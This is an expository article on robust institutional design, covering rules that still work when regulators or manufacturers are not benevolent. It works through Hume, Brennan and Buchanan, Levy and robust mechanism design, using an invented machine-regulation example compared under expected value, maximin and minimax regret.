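# Robust institutional design: writing rules that still work when regulators or manufacturers are not benevolent

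## What does it mean for a rule to work when people are not benevolent?

Robust institutional design is the study of rules that still give acceptable results when the people who apply or must obey them do not want what the rule-writer wanted. Much of its literature comes from constitutional political economy, a branch of economics that compares whole sets of rules by how people would behave under each. The field mainly studies *institutions*, which are lasting sets of rules, offices and procedures that determine who may do what and what happens when people break the rules. In the regulation of dangerous products, a typical case, a legislature writes a safety law, an agency applies it and firms obey it. This works fairly well if the agency and firms are *benevolent*, meaning that they aim at the public's welfare as the rule-writer understands it, and the field studies what happens when they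 are not.

In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan explain the basic idea with the example of someone hiring a builder for a house. The job needs a large payment in advance, so a builder who defaults can do the owner real damage. The owner checks several builders' reputations and turns away any who seem likely to cheat, and so hires one the owner believes is honest. The owner and a lawyer then write the contract on the working assumption that this same builder is a rogue who will defraud the owner if given the chance. Levy (2002), in *Robust Institutions*, quotes an earlier version in which the owner assumes that the builder "is going to fleece you".

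A client can hire a builder because he seems honest and still write the contract for the case where he is not, since the contract matters only if that belief turns out to be wrong. Brennan and Buchanan add that a formal contract may not be worth the legal fees. Scholars disagree about whether the same working assumption suits a whole constitution. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, a reply in the same tradition, argues that every existing defence of it fails.

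### The designer, the regulator, the manufacturer and the public

The owner of the house has met the builder and deals with the builder directly, which most rule-writers cannot do. Suppose instead that a town council must write one set of building rules for all future houses and send an inspector to apply them. The council has not met the people who will build and inspect houses twenty years from now, and either group may cheat. *Agent Type, Social Contracts, and Constitutional Mythologies* describes the same difficulty at the scale of a state, where the government needs enough power to stop private people from preying on one another but can use that power to prey on them itself.

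The council in this story is the *designer*, the person or body that writes the rules before anyone knows who will apply them. A designer can fix an institution's *objective features*, which are its powers, procedures, pay, information flows and penalties. A designer cannot legislate its *subjective features*, which are the motives, beliefs, values and loyalties of its staff. A law can require inspectors to hold an engineering degree, but it can't make them care whether the roof falls in. The designer also knows less than anyone else about the particular case, because it has not happened yet when the rules are written. Designers have their own interests too. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), a paper that applies institutional economics to AI systems, gives the example of a legislator who writes loopholes into the tax code for constituents. Most of the analysis treats the designer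 as well-meaning, which is a simplification.

The *manufacturer* is the firm that makes the regulated product. It usually knows the product best, because it ran the tests and saw the failures, and it can disclose, misrepresent or hide what it found. The *regulator* is the official or agency that applies the rule. It sees what the manufacturer hands over and whatever its own staff can find, and it can approve, refuse, attach conditions, inspect or ignore problems. Which of these options it has depends on its *discretion*, the freedom a rule leaves an official to decide case by case. The public uses the product or lives near it, and often learns of a defect only when somebody gets hurt. Members of the public can vote, complain and sue, but much of their power depends on a *watchdog*, an outsider such as a journalist, consumer group or court that can expose or overturn the regulator's decisions.

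### What "not benevolent" covers

Greed is the motive that economists model most often. Brennan and Buchanan assume that officials, like traders, use whatever power the rules allow for private gain. A manufacturer that hides a bad test result to protect its sales fits that model well. But under the definition of benevolence, people can fail to be benevolent for reasons other than greed, and a rule that withstands greed may not withstand those other motives. Wisniewski (2011) similarly argues in *Robust Political Economy and the Question of Motivations* that motives vary along several dimensions besides how benevolent or selfish they are.

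A regulator is *captured* when it comes to serve the firms it regulates. This can happen through bribes, or because officials hope for jobs in the industry. It can also happen without any dishonesty at the agency, when officials pick up the outlook of the industry engineers they work with, or rely on the firms for information until the agency adopts their view of the risks. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill used a broader term from Jeremy Bentham, "sinister interests", for any interests that conflict with the general good.

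A partisan regulator might approve a supporter's product and refuse a rival's identical one even if no one pays them to. In *Federalist No. 10* (1787), James Madison wrote that zeal for different opinions and attachment to rival leaders divide people into parties. He thought people were so prone to hostility that, with nothing substantial to fight over, they would fight over "the most frivolous and fanciful distinctions".

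Malice is rarer than greed and has different effects. In an example from Brennan and Buchanan, M enjoys hurting N and spends a fifth of all income doing so, with each dollar spent causing a dollar's worth of harm. N is indifferent to M, but each dollar N can remove from M's income spares N twenty cents of harm, so N now has a reason to harm M. Malice also makes penalties less effective. A greedy firm stops when the expected fine exceeds the profit, but an official who already pays to do harm may accept a moderate fine as an added cost.

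Regulators who sincerely disagree with a law's aims also count as non-benevolent in the sense used here. In a footnote to *The normative purpose of economic ‘science’* (1981), Brennan and Buchanan observe that even people who all want to serve the public will, with imperfect information, see the public interest differently. In their later book, they expect high office to go to those who most want power for their "personal projects", moral or otherwise. Suppose a regulator honestly believes that cheap machines matter more than a few injuries, but the law's drafters believed the reverse. Calling that regulator non-benevolent assigns no blame, and the drafters may have been the ones who were wrong. It means only that the regulator will push towards results the designer did not want, which a designer has to expect from principled and corrupt regulators alike.

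### Lack of goodwill and lack of knowledge

An official who wants to do the right thing can still do the wrong thing out of ignorance. The distinction between ignorance and bad motives is old. *Federalist No. 57*, by Hamilton or Madison, asks for rulers with both the "wisdom to discern" and the "virtue to pursue" the common good. Mill's chapter *Of the Infirmities and Dangers to Which Representative Government Is Liable* likewise divides the dangers of every form of government into two kinds, ignorance and incapacity in the first and interests that differ from the general welfare in the second.

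In *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, Boettke and Leeson (2004) turn the distinction into a method by assuming away one problem to study the other. They first assume that everyone is benevolent and ask how people would find out what to do. They then assume that everyone knows everything and ask what reason people have to do it. Their main example is the dispute over central planning in the 1920s and 1930s. The socialist economist Oskar Lange held that planners' motives were outside the scope of economics, and the opponents of planning, Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, argued on those terms, granting that the planners were benevolent. Mises objected that without private ownership of mines, factories and other means of production, there are no market prices for them, and without prices a planner can't tell which use of a ton of steel is worth more. Hayek added that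 the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, much of it in a form that nobody could write down and send to a ministry. Their arguments describe how an institution can fail even when everyone in it behaves well, though one may doubt that they settle the case against planning.

*Risk Taking And Our Renovation Contract*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, describes the restoration of an old house under a fixed-price contract. The owner was delighted with the plaster and the woodwork, but the deal went badly for both sides because the fixed price left the contractor carrying the risk of whatever was inside the walls, a problem that a clause against fraud would not have solved.

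A regulator's bad motives and lack of information require different remedies. Suppose two officials approve the same defective product. One took a bribe, and the other never saw the test that revealed the defect. The approvals look identical from outside, but stiffer penalties for corruption would do nothing about the uninformed official, and a better laboratory would do little about the bribed one, who would ignore its findings. In practice, the two problems also worsen each other, because a manufacturer can exploit only what the regulator does not know, and a captured regulator has good reason not to find out. *Introduction* (Cowen, 2016), an overview of this research, lists studying such interactions as one of the research's uses. *Robust political economy* (Leeson and Subrick, 2006) defines robustness in terms of departures from both ideal motives and ideal information.

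### Three rules for one risky machine

The following example and its figures are invented. A manufacturer wants to sell a useful new machine that can kill a bystander if it runs too fast. The designer has three rules to choose from.

- Rule D leaves approval to the regulator's discretion.
- Rule S also lets the regulator decide, but a separate investigator tests the machine and publishes the evidence.
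- Rule F sets a maximum speed in the law itself and allows no exceptions.

The table gives the social value of each rule, meaning all benefits minus all harms and costs, in arbitrary units. Zero is the social value if nobody sells the machine. "Bad" means "not benevolent". People's motives change from row to row, but what they can know stays the same.

| Case | Rule D | Rule S | Rule F |
|---|---|---|---|
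| Both benevolent | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Only the manufacturer bad | 70 | 65 | 35 |
| Only the regulator bad | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| Both bad | −200 | −20 | 30 |

When the manufacturer and regulator are both benevolent, the manufacturer reports its tests candidly and the regulator fits the conditions to the use, such as full speed in a fenced factory and half speed on a building site. Rule D captures all of that value. Rule S gives nearly the same decisions but pays for an unnecessary investigator and delays the machine's sale. Rule F loses the most value because its legal limit applies even in the fenced factory. Brennan and Buchanan make this point about a balanced-budget amendment to the US Constitution, which would restrain reckless politicians but might also stop far-sighted ones from steadying the economy.

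If only the manufacturer is bad, it holds back the worst test results. Under Rule D, an honest regulator catches much of this by asking questions, but not all, and the value drops by 30. Under Rule S, the investigator finds more of the hidden results, so the value drops by 15, but the cost of the procedure still leaves S slightly behind D. Under Rule F, the manufacturer can gain little by hiding test results, since anyone can measure a machine's speed.

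When a bad regulator faces an honest manufacturer, the worst approvals never come up, because the firm warns its customers and does not offer a machine it knows to be dangerous. The regulator can still do harm by stalling a good machine, favouring a competitor or imposing pointless conditions. Rule D gives the regulator the most room to do this and loses 60. Rule S comes out just ahead because published evidence makes a groundless refusal harder to defend.

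The rules differ most in the bottom row, where no honest party is left to prevent disaster, as one did in each of the two middle rows. Under Rule D the manufacturer offers the dangerous version, hides the evidence, and gets its approval. If the losses from the two kinds of misconduct simply added up, D would lose 30 and 60 and end at 10. It ends at −200 because each party removes the check on the other. Rule S would end at 30 by the same addition but ends at −20, because the investigator's evidence lets a watchdog force the machine off the market, but only after some people have died. Under Rule F the losses do add, 5 and 5, and the result is 30.

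That 30 rests on two assumptions. The first is that someone other than the regulator, such as a court, is willing to enforce the speed limit. The second is that the designer chose a sensible limit before seeing the machine, which depends on the designer's knowledge rather than anyone's motives.

How robust are the three rules, then? The term comes from statistics, where a robust method is one that still performs tolerably when its assumptions fail. Levy carried it over to institutions: an institution is robust if there is a finite bound on what people lose when the assumption behind its design turns out false. Write *U* for performance and *m* for the bound, and the condition is

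*U*(assumption true) − *U*(assumption false) ≤ *m*.

If we assume that both are benevolent but the bottom row holds instead, the loss is 300 for D, 100 for S and 10 for F. But the size of the loss is an incomplete test, because a rule worth −500 in every row would lose nothing and still be useless. From here on, a *robust rule* is one whose results stay acceptable across a stated range of motives and beliefs. A rule's *guarantee* is the lowest figure in its column, which is the worst result it can give over the range considered. The guarantee is −200 for D, −20 for S and 30 for F.

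The stated range matters. *Robust Against Whom?* (Cowen 2018) argues that the ranking of institutions can change with how bad the worst conduct is assumed to be, so a minimal state, which much of this literature favours, may be less robust than some conservative or social democratic alternatives. Likewise, in the machine example, Rule S loses its guarantee if the manufacturer can also bribe the investigator, and Rule F is no longer safe if the regulator can quietly rewrite the speed limit.

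In the table, D is best in the first two rows, S in the third and F in the fourth. A designer who expects people to be honest most of the time would give up 60 units in the top row by choosing F over D, but would gain 230 in the bottom row. How to weigh those amounts depends on how likely each row is and whether the designer can estimate those likelihoods.

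## Why plan for bad motives, and how much weight should they get?

The simplest approach is to write every rule as if everyone who applies or obeys it has only bad motives. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), reported this as an established maxim among political writers, who held that whoever designs the checks and controls of a government ought to suppose every man "a knave" who acts only from private interest. Hume agreed, but found it odd "that a maxim should be true in politics, which is false in fact".

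Part of Hume's explanation is that people behave worse in groups. Most people want a good name, which keeps them honest in private dealings. But a party member can keep a good name within the party by doing whatever helps it, and soon learns to ignore opponents' complaints. The rest of the explanation is that an assembly decides by majority. If private interest sways 51 of its 100 members, the assembly acts as it would if private interest swayed them all. Treating the assembly as a knave can then be accurate even though treating each member as one would be unfair. By the same reasoning, however, an assembly with 49 knaves acts like one with none. Hume answered this by asserting, in a parenthesis, that self-interest will always influence the majority.

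Hume advised looking at the separate interest of each body in a government and asking whether the division of power leads that interest to serve the public. His test case was the British House of Commons, which controlled the money and could have used it to strip the Crown of its powers one at a time. Hume thought it had not done so because the Crown had many offices to hand out and individual members wanted them. Opponents called this corruption, and Hume answered that some degree of it was necessary. But in the same passage he wrote that the Crown gets its majority with the help of "the honest and disinterested part of the house", so even his own example of a government designed for knaves needs some honest members.

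Alexander Hamilton took the maxim and its wording from Hume's essay, and James Madison applied similar reasoning to constitutional design. In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), Madison proposed giving the members of each branch of government the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches, so that ambition would counteract ambition. He called such devices "auxiliary precautions" and still considered dependence on the people the main control on government, so he gave bad motives a great deal of weight but not all of it.

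### Why the average official is a poor guide

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan argue that worse-than-average officials do more harm than better-than-average ones make up for. They therefore oppose writing rules for how officials behave on average, even if few officials are knaves and many are public-spirited.

Suppose that harm equals the square of exploitation, the extent to which an official uses the office for private gain. If one official is at level 0 and another is at level 2, they do harm of 0 and 4, an average of 2. Their average level of exploitation is 1, which would produce a harm of only 1. A designer who measures average conduct correctly and plans for it therefore expects half the harm that actually occurs.

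Brennan and Buchanan use monopoly to show why harm would grow with the square of the overcharge, and some invented prices make the example easier to follow. Suppose a ferry crossing costs $2 to provide. At a fare of $2, eight people cross, and each extra dollar makes one more person stay at home. A ferry owner who wants the most profit charges $6. Four people who would have paid more than the crossing costs then stay at home, and they lose about $2 of benefit each, or $8 in all. At a fare of $4, only two people stay at home, and they lose about $1 each, or $2 in all. Halving the overcharge halves both the number of people who stay at home and what each of them loses, so the total loss falls to a quarter. Now suppose half the ferries charge $6 and the other half, out of public spirit, charge $2. The average fare is $4, but the average loss is $4 per ferry, twice what it would be if every ferry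 charged $4.

This stops well short of Hume's maxim. If the levels of exploitation are 0 and 2, the single level that gives the right average harm is the square root of 2, about 1.4, which is worse than the average of 1 but well below the worst case of 2. Brennan and Buchanan say that the right model is only "somewhat closer" to the worst case than the average is. They still treat the pure profit-seeker as near enough, but the numbers alone do not justify that.

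The argument also depends on each increase in exploitation doing more harm than the last, and sometimes it does less. The first forged safety certificate may destroy buyers' trust in every certificate, so the tenth may do little further harm. If harm grew as the square root of exploitation, two officials at levels 0 and 2 would do an average of about 0.7 units of harm, compared with 1 unit each for two officials at level 1, so planning for the average official would be too pessimistic.

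A designer who knows how conduct varies does not need to plan around a single kind of official. In *Virtue and Self-Interest in the Design of Constitutional Institutions*, the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser (2002) lists four ways to assign motives. The designer can use whichever theory best predicts behaviour, assume the best behaviour, assume the worst, or work out a rule's results under every theory and weight them by how likely each theory is to be right. The ferry example supports the last approach over relying on the single best-fitting theory, but it gives no special support to assuming the worst.

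Brennan and Buchanan have other reasons for pessimism, though. They argue that a few bad actors can change how everybody else behaves. In one of their games, cheating a partner who cooperates gains a player only one dollar, but cooperating with a partner who cheats costs the player twenty. A mildly generous player, who values a dollar in the partner's pocket at ten cents, will cooperate with someone who is sure to cooperate too, but will cooperate with strangers only if about 90% of them can be expected to do the same. A minority of cheats not much above 10% can therefore make everyone cheat. Brennan and Buchanan also compare the power-seekers they expect in high office to bidders for a monopoly, where the highest bid is likely to come from whoever intends to exploit it most.

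Kornhauser doubts that selfishness generally drives out other motives. Who ends up in office depends on how the office works. A patronage system, which hands out government jobs as political rewards, recruits different people than a civil service does. Even in markets, it is uncertain that selection favours self-interest. In some models, firms that maximise profit are sure to fail eventually, while some other firms have a chance of surviving forever. Kornhauser adds that self-interest isn't the worst motive. A malicious official would do more harm than a selfish one, and an official who acted at random probably would too.

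A worse problem for Hume's maxim is that a rule that works on knaves may work badly on better people. Kornhauser uses the example of plea bargaining. If two suspects both stay silent, each serves six months, and if both confess, each serves three years. If only one confesses, that suspect gets probation and the other gets five years. A selfish suspect does better by confessing whatever the other does, so two selfish suspects both confess. Two suspects who care only about each other both stay silent. Kornhauser concludes that the same institution gives different results with different people in it, and here the suspects do better if they are altruists. The prosecutor does worse, however, because altruists don't confess in response to the deal.

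More virtue does not always help. Kornhauser cites a model of arbitration by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein in which judges vote on a case. If the judges care only about deciding correctly, they can settle into a bad pattern of voting as well as a good one. If they care only about being on the winning side, no procedure ensures the best result. If they care about both, there is a procedure whose only stable voting pattern gives the best result. According to Kornhauser, Brennan has since given up the position that he and Buchanan defended. A designer can still reasonably plan for knaves, but also has to test the rule on decent people, and Rule F in the machine example does poorly with them.

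### Levy's comparison with statistics

Statisticians also have to choose a method before they know whether its assumptions hold. If five weighings of a stone give 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 kilograms, the mean and the median (the middle value) are both 10. If someone records the last reading as 111, the mean jumps to 30 but the median stays at 10. The mean is the simplest case of least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data. Students learn a proof that least squares is the best method when errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Levy complains that they don't learn how small its advantage over robust methods is in that case, or that its disadvantage can grow without limit in others.

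Levy compares assuming benevolence in politics to assuming a normal distribution in statistics. Economists who thought a planned economy could outperform a market economy assumed that planners would be public-spirited. In Levy's account, the planners used the theory to fool the public and enrich themselves. He finds the same issue in the eighteenth-century moralist William Paley's discussion of murder. Paley argued that anyone who permits the assassination of a rich tyrant with a generous heir must also permit every killing for which the killer gives the same reason. The permission might do good if only benevolent people used it, but it can't be limited to them.

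Levy thinks that robustness matters most when someone proposes an institution that does not exist yet. There are no observations of how it works, so any theory of how it will work has probably left something out. His definition of a robust institution sets a finite bound, *m*, on the loss when that theory fails, but the formula printed in his paper is

*m* < *U*(*I* | τ) − *U*(*I* | ∼τ),

where *U* is the performance of the institution *I*, τ is the assumption behind its design (here, benevolence) and ∼τ means that the assumption is false. Read literally, this requires the loss to be *larger* than *m*, which is the reverse of what Levy's text says. If *m* were 50, Rule D would count as robust for losing 300 and Rule F would fail for losing only 10. The inequality sign is evidently a slip.

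Even with the sign reversed, the definition has a second problem, because every finite loss has some finite bound. Rule D loses 300 when both parties are bad, so it is robust if *m* is 300. If *m* is 150, Rules S and F pass and D fails. If *m* is 50, only F passes. The definition is therefore meaningful only if the designer fixes *m* in advance, since a designer who chose it after seeing the figures could call any rule robust.

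The analogy is also limited because, as Farrant (2004) objects in *Robust Institutions: The Logic of Levy?*, a constitution resists bad officials only if somebody enforces it, whereas the median resists a misread weight by arithmetic alone. Levy offered Farrant a parallel from statistics, where, as far as he knew, nothing is robust everywhere. The median, for example, is robust to a few wild values but fragile when the data fall into two widely separated groups. If the readings are 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, changing one 0 to a 10 moves the median from 0 to 10 but the mean only from 4 to 6.

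### Hard cases and rival systems

Boettke and Leeson apply robustness to whole economic systems. They distinguish the *easy case* for a system, where people have whatever virtues it needs, from the *hard case*, where they don't. They favour liberalism, by which they mean private property and free exchange, so they give it the hard case and socialism the easy one. Under liberalism, Adam Smith's selfish butcher still supplies dinner, and drivers who have never heard of a disaster at a distant oil field still use less petrol because the price goes up. Socialist planners fail even with the best motives, as Mises and Hayek had argued.

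If the worst result of one system beats the best result of another, we can choose between them without estimating probabilities. Few comparisons are that clear. Rule F's worst result is 30 and Rule D's best is 100, so this test cannot rank them. Even the weaker claim that one system does worse than another under every assumption is hard to prove. Levy reads Mises and Hayek as trying to prove this about central planning, and says they did not persuade even Buchanan.

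The test also depends on identifying the hard case correctly, and Wisniewski thinks Boettke and Leeson got it wrong for both systems. Universal selfishness is not the worst case for liberalism, because producers in a market learn what to produce by pursuing profit. Totally selfless producers would give their goods away and soon run out. Benevolence is not the best case for socialism either. Soviet officials took bribes to ignore black markets, and Wisniewski argues that this kept the system going longer than honest officials would have.

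Wisniewski suggests testing other kinds of motive, such as whether people are peaceful or aggressive, and diligent or lazy. He still expects liberalism to win, arguing that people in a free society would identify and shun cheats, and that violent people would lose out in the long run because aggression costs more than cooperation. He gives no data for these predictions, and a community could suffer a great deal before violent people lost out. But the objection that selfish motives are not necessarily the worst holds whichever system is better, so a designer has to work out which motives would damage each rule most.

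In *Robust Political Economy*, the fullest defence of this approach, Mark Pennington instead argues for making the same assumptions about officials as about people in markets. Cowen explains that Pennington objects to critics who find ignorance and selfishness in markets and then propose to correct them with officials who have neither. Boettke and Leeson deliberately choose assumptions that are less favourable to their own side. This is a fair way to argue, provided the assumptions really are the least favourable ones, but Wisniewski denies that they are.

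Cowen also answers the charge that the approach brings in conclusions about free markets without arguing for them. The method is to examine how an institution performs when knowledge and goodwill are limited, and a defender of the welfare state can use it too. It does not depend on officials being as selfish as traders, which Cowen concedes the evidence does not confirm. Self-interest only has to be a *potential* problem. This modest claim is probably right and gives designers a reason to plan for bad motives, but it does not establish how much they should give up to guard against them.

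### Choosing among the three rules for the machine

Three standard criteria each lead to a different choice of rule for the risky machine: discretion (D), discretion with published evidence (S) or a legal speed limit (F).

*Expected value* multiplies each result by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose that both parties are benevolent with probability 0.7, only the manufacturer is bad with probability 0.15, only the regulator is bad with probability 0.1, and both are bad with probability 0.05. Rule D is then worth

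0.7 × 100 + 0.15 × 70 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.05 × (−200) = 74.5.

The same sum gives 69.25 for S and 38.25 for F, so D scores highest. But raising the chance that both are bad from 5% to about 8%, with the other chances shrinking in proportion, is enough to put S ahead.

The result also depends on how often the manufacturer and the regulator are bad at the same time. With the probabilities above, the manufacturer is bad 20% of the time and the regulator 15%. If those totals stay the same but regulators go bad only where there is a bad manufacturer to capture them, both are bad 15% of the time, only the manufacturer is bad 5% of the time, and neither is bad 80% of the time. Rule D then falls to 53.5, and S is clearly better at 64.25. Rule F stays at 38.25 because its losses from the two kinds of misconduct add together. A designer therefore could not choose between D and S using only separate surveys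 of honesty among firms and among officials.

*Maximin* ignores the probabilities and picks rule F, which has the best guarantee. Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, traces the criterion to the statistician Abraham Wald, who thought it reasonable when the probabilities are unknown or do not exist.

Another statistician, Leonard Savage, found maximin too pessimistic and proposed *minimax regret*. A rule's *regret* in a given case is its shortfall from the best rule for that case. When both parties are benevolent, D is best with 100, so the regret is 0 for D, 20 for S and 60 for F. When both are bad, F is best with 30, so the regret is 230 for D, 50 for S and 0 for F. No regret in the two middle cases exceeds 35. The largest regret is 230 for D, 50 for S and 60 for F, so S is the minimax regret choice because its largest regret is the smallest.

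| Criterion | Rule D | Rule S | Rule F | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 74.5 | 69.25 | 38.25 | D |
| Largest regret | 230 | 50 | 60 | S |
| Guarantee | −200 | −20 | 30 | F |

The choice under minimax regret can depend on an option the designer would reject, even though the method looks like a sensible compromise here. Suppose a court strikes down Rule D before the designer decides. This should make no difference, since the designer was not going to choose D. But without D, the best available result when both parties are benevolent is S's 80, so F's regret in that case drops from 60 to 40. F's largest regret is now 40 and S's is still 50, so the choice switches from S to F. Anyone who can add or remove proposals could use this to steer the decision.

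A designer can also set an *acceptability threshold*, the worst result a rule may produce in any case within the range. The designer discards the rules that fail and picks the one with the highest expected value from the rest. If the threshold is −50, D fails and S beats F. If the threshold is 0, meaning the law must never leave people worse off than if nobody sold the machine, only F passes. A looser version tolerates a small chance, say 1%, of falling below the threshold. Setting a threshold fits the definition of a robust rule and makes the designer state in advance how bad a result the public should have to bear. The figure is a value judgment, and people who would be near the machine may set it higher than people who would profit from it.

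Rough estimates of the probabilities are often good enough for choosing a rule, which weakens the case for discarding them. Suppose that only the first and last cases can occur, and that the last has probability *p*. The expected values are 100 − 300*p* for D, 80 − 100*p* for S and 40 − 10*p* for F. Rule D is best when *p* is below 10%, S is best from there up to about 44%, and F is best above that. A designer who knows only that *p* is between 15% and 40% can therefore still choose S.

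### Does maximin give up too much?

Maximin would pick Rule F even if the chance that both parties are bad were one in a thousand. If only the first and last cases were possible, Rule D would then be worth 99.7 on average and Rule F just under 40, so the public would give up about 60% of the machine's value to avoid something that almost never happens. Barlevy quotes the economist Lars Svensson's similar complaint that "highly unlikely models can come to dominate the outcome".

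Barlevy illustrates the dispute with a puzzle about a hiker who is one mile from a long straight road but cannot see it and has forgotten which direction it lies in. The hiker can be sure of reaching it by walking a mile in any direction and then following a circle round the starting point, which takes at most 1 + 2π miles, or about 7.28. The route with the shortest worst case takes at most about 6.40 miles. A critic can say that the hiker is unlikely to try every wrong direction before the right one, and should take a route that is shorter on average.

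Barlevy's main reply is that if nobody can assign probabilities, the critic cannot call the worst case improbable. A rule that does best in the worst case will often do well in similar cases too, so it is not always tailored to a single freak event. The economist Christopher Sims answers that decision-makers should assign subjective probabilities anyway. Otherwise they can violate the *sure-thing principle*, which says that someone who would prefer an action whichever way an uncertain event turned out should also prefer it before finding out. Barlevy considers this a matter of taste, and notes that many people in experiments dislike unknown odds enough to break Sims's rules. That may be a good defence of a hiker's caution, but it is a weaker defence of a legislature's, because other people bear the consequences.

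The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule makes a different argument against worst-case thinking in constitutional law. According to Harvard Law School's summary, he argues that precautions against official abuse can create or worsen the risks they are supposed to prevent, and that a designer should weigh all the risks together. Posner, in *Adrian Vermeule on The Constitution of Risk*, gives the example of recess appointments, which let a US president fill offices temporarily while the Senate is away. An appeals court restricted them in *Noel Canning*, apparently fearing that presidents would otherwise bypass the Senate altogether. Posner thinks the court overlooked the risk that important offices would stay empty.

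This criticism is partly about using maximin badly. Suppose the machine can also clear rubble after an earthquake, but only at full speed, so Rule F's speed limit would lead to deaths that bring its result down to −100. Suppose also that D and S let an honest regulator waive the limit. Once the earthquake is on the list of cases, F's guarantee is −100 and S's is still −20, so maximin picks S. A designer who lists only cases where officials abuse their power, and none where they have too little to act, will always find the tightest rule safest.

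Vermeule's alternative, weighing all the risks, requires some idea of how likely they are. But Vermeule says in *The Constitution of Risk* that people who write constitutions act under "profound uncertainty", because theories about the long-run effects of constitutions are so poor. That is the condition for which Wald recommended maximin. The disagreement is old. Vermeule (2012), in *Precautionary Principles in Constitutional Law*, counts Hamilton among the early critics of constitutional precautions, although Hamilton had also repeated Hume's maxim about knaves.

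The strength of the precaution should probably depend on the stakes and on how much is known. Where officials have applied similar rules for decades, a designer can estimate how often they misbehave and use expected value. Where no such record exists and a mistake would be very large and hard to reverse, a threshold or a guarantee deserves more weight.

### Just outside the range

Every guarantee depends on the range of cases the designer considers. In the hiker's puzzle, the facts set the range, because the road must lie somewhere on the edge of a circle one mile in radius. In economic policy, as Barlevy points out, someone has to choose the range, usually by starting from a favoured model and deciding how far to stray from it. Cowen's question about whom an institution is robust against matters because someone also has to choose which motives to consider.

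Widening the range to include every possible case does not solve the problem. Suppose the designer of the machine rules adds a case in which the courts are bad too. The manufacturer can then ignore Rule F's speed limit, and nobody can use the investigator's evidence under Rule S to force the machine off the market. If the worst outcome under all three rules is −200, maximin gives no reason to choose one over another. For maximin to be useful, a designer has to assume that some people will behave tolerably.

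Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that a guarantee can also fail completely just outside the assumed range. In their simplest example, a seller knows only the median value that buyers place on a product. If the median is $100 and the seller charges $100, at least half the buyers will pay it, which guarantees an average of at least $50 per buyer. No other pricing method guarantees as much. But if every buyer actually values the product at $99, the true median is only 1% below the assumed one, yet nobody buys and the seller gets nothing.

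Minimax regret can fail in the same way. In an example from Ball and Kattwinkel, an agent proposes a project and a principal accepts or rejects it, much as a manufacturer proposes a product to a regulator. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and the principal assumes every available project is worth at least 0.5 to the agent. The best policy under that assumption is to accept any project worth at least two-thirds to the principal, and to accept any other with a probability of 0.5 divided by its value to the agent. The principal's regret then never exceeds one-third.

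Suppose a good project is worth 0.5 to the agent and 1 to the principal, and a useless one is worth 1 to the agent and 0 to the principal. Proposing the good project gives the agent 0.5 for certain. Proposing the useless one gives the agent 1 with probability 0.5, which has the same expected value, so the agent is willing to propose the good one. But if the good project is worth only 0.49 to the agent, the agent proposes the useless one, and the principal's regret rises from 0 to 1.

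Extending the range a little does not remove the problem, because new cases will lie just beyond the new boundary. Ball and Kattwinkel instead ask whether results worsen gradually as cases move outside the range. They prove that for some kinds of range they do, whatever rule the designer picks. One such kind fixes the average of a quantity that varies smoothly, such as the average value that buyers place on a product (within known limits). Kinds without this guarantee include those that fix a median or another percentile, and those that treat everything beyond a certain limit as impossible.

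Rules against misconduct often rely on limits of the unsafe kind. Suppose a legislature believes no manufacturer can gain more than $1 million by hiding a test result, and sets the expected fine at exactly $1 million. If the belief is right, no manufacturer can profit by hiding a result. If some can gain $1.01 million, the fine may deter none of them, and the harm from what they hide could be far larger than the extra $10,000. A fine that rises with the manufacturer's gain would avoid this sudden failure, but the regulator would have to find out the gain, which the manufacturer has a strong incentive to conceal.

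## How can a rule restrain a manufacturer who knows more than the regulator?

Many contracts and rules that economists have proved optimal are as fragile as the fine of exactly $1 million, because the proofs assume that the designer knows exact costs, probabilities and beliefs. In *robust mechanism design*, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules that require less knowledge. A *mechanism* is any set of rules that ties what people receive to what they do or report. The designer lists what might be true, without giving every possibility a probability, and looks for the rule with the best guarantee or the smallest maximum regret. The models usually involve a self-interested firm or employee who knows more than the rule-maker, and usually assume that the rule-maker is honest and can enforce the rule.

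### A contract that a small doubt can undo

Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, gives the example of a buyer and a seller who agree to trade a product that does not exist yet. The product will be worth $60 to the buyer if its quality is high and $40 if it is low, and it costs the seller nothing to make. They want to split the gain equally, by trading at $30 if the quality is high and $20 if it is low. Both will see the quality, but a court won't, so it can't enforce a contract that simply lists the two prices.

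The economists John Moore and Rafael Repullo found a solution to this problem. The buyer reports the quality, and the seller either accepts the report and sells at the matching price or challenges a report of low quality. After a challenge, the buyer pays a large fine and may then buy the product for $55. If the quality is actually high, the buyer takes the offer because the product is worth $60, and the seller earns more than the $20 from accepting the report. If the quality is actually low, the buyer refuses and the seller loses the sale. The seller therefore challenges only false reports, and the buyer tells the truth to avoid the fine.

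Now suppose that the buyer and seller each have a very small chance of misjudging the quality. A seller who sees high quality and receives a report of low quality can no longer be sure that the buyer is lying. If buyers normally tell the truth, the best explanation is that one of the two made a mistake, even though mistakes are very unlikely, and the seller can't tell which of them made it. That makes the seller much less willing to challenge the report, so the buyer has less reason to be truthful. A safety regulator that relies on rival firms to challenge a manufacturer's false reports could run into the same problem.

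### Paying a fixed share of the result

Suppose a town pays a factory to clean up a river. The town can measure how much cleaner the water gets, but it can't see what the factory does, and the factory knows far more about ways to treat water. The town knows of one method, which produces a cleanup worth *y* on average and costs the factory *c*. The factory may have other methods that the town has never heard of, and some may be cheap but ineffective.

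*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) solves this problem for any *principal* (here, the town) who hires an *agent* (the factory). The principal wants the payment rule with the best guarantee, whatever other actions the agent turns out to have. This rule is a *linear contract*, which pays the agent a fixed share *a* of the value produced.

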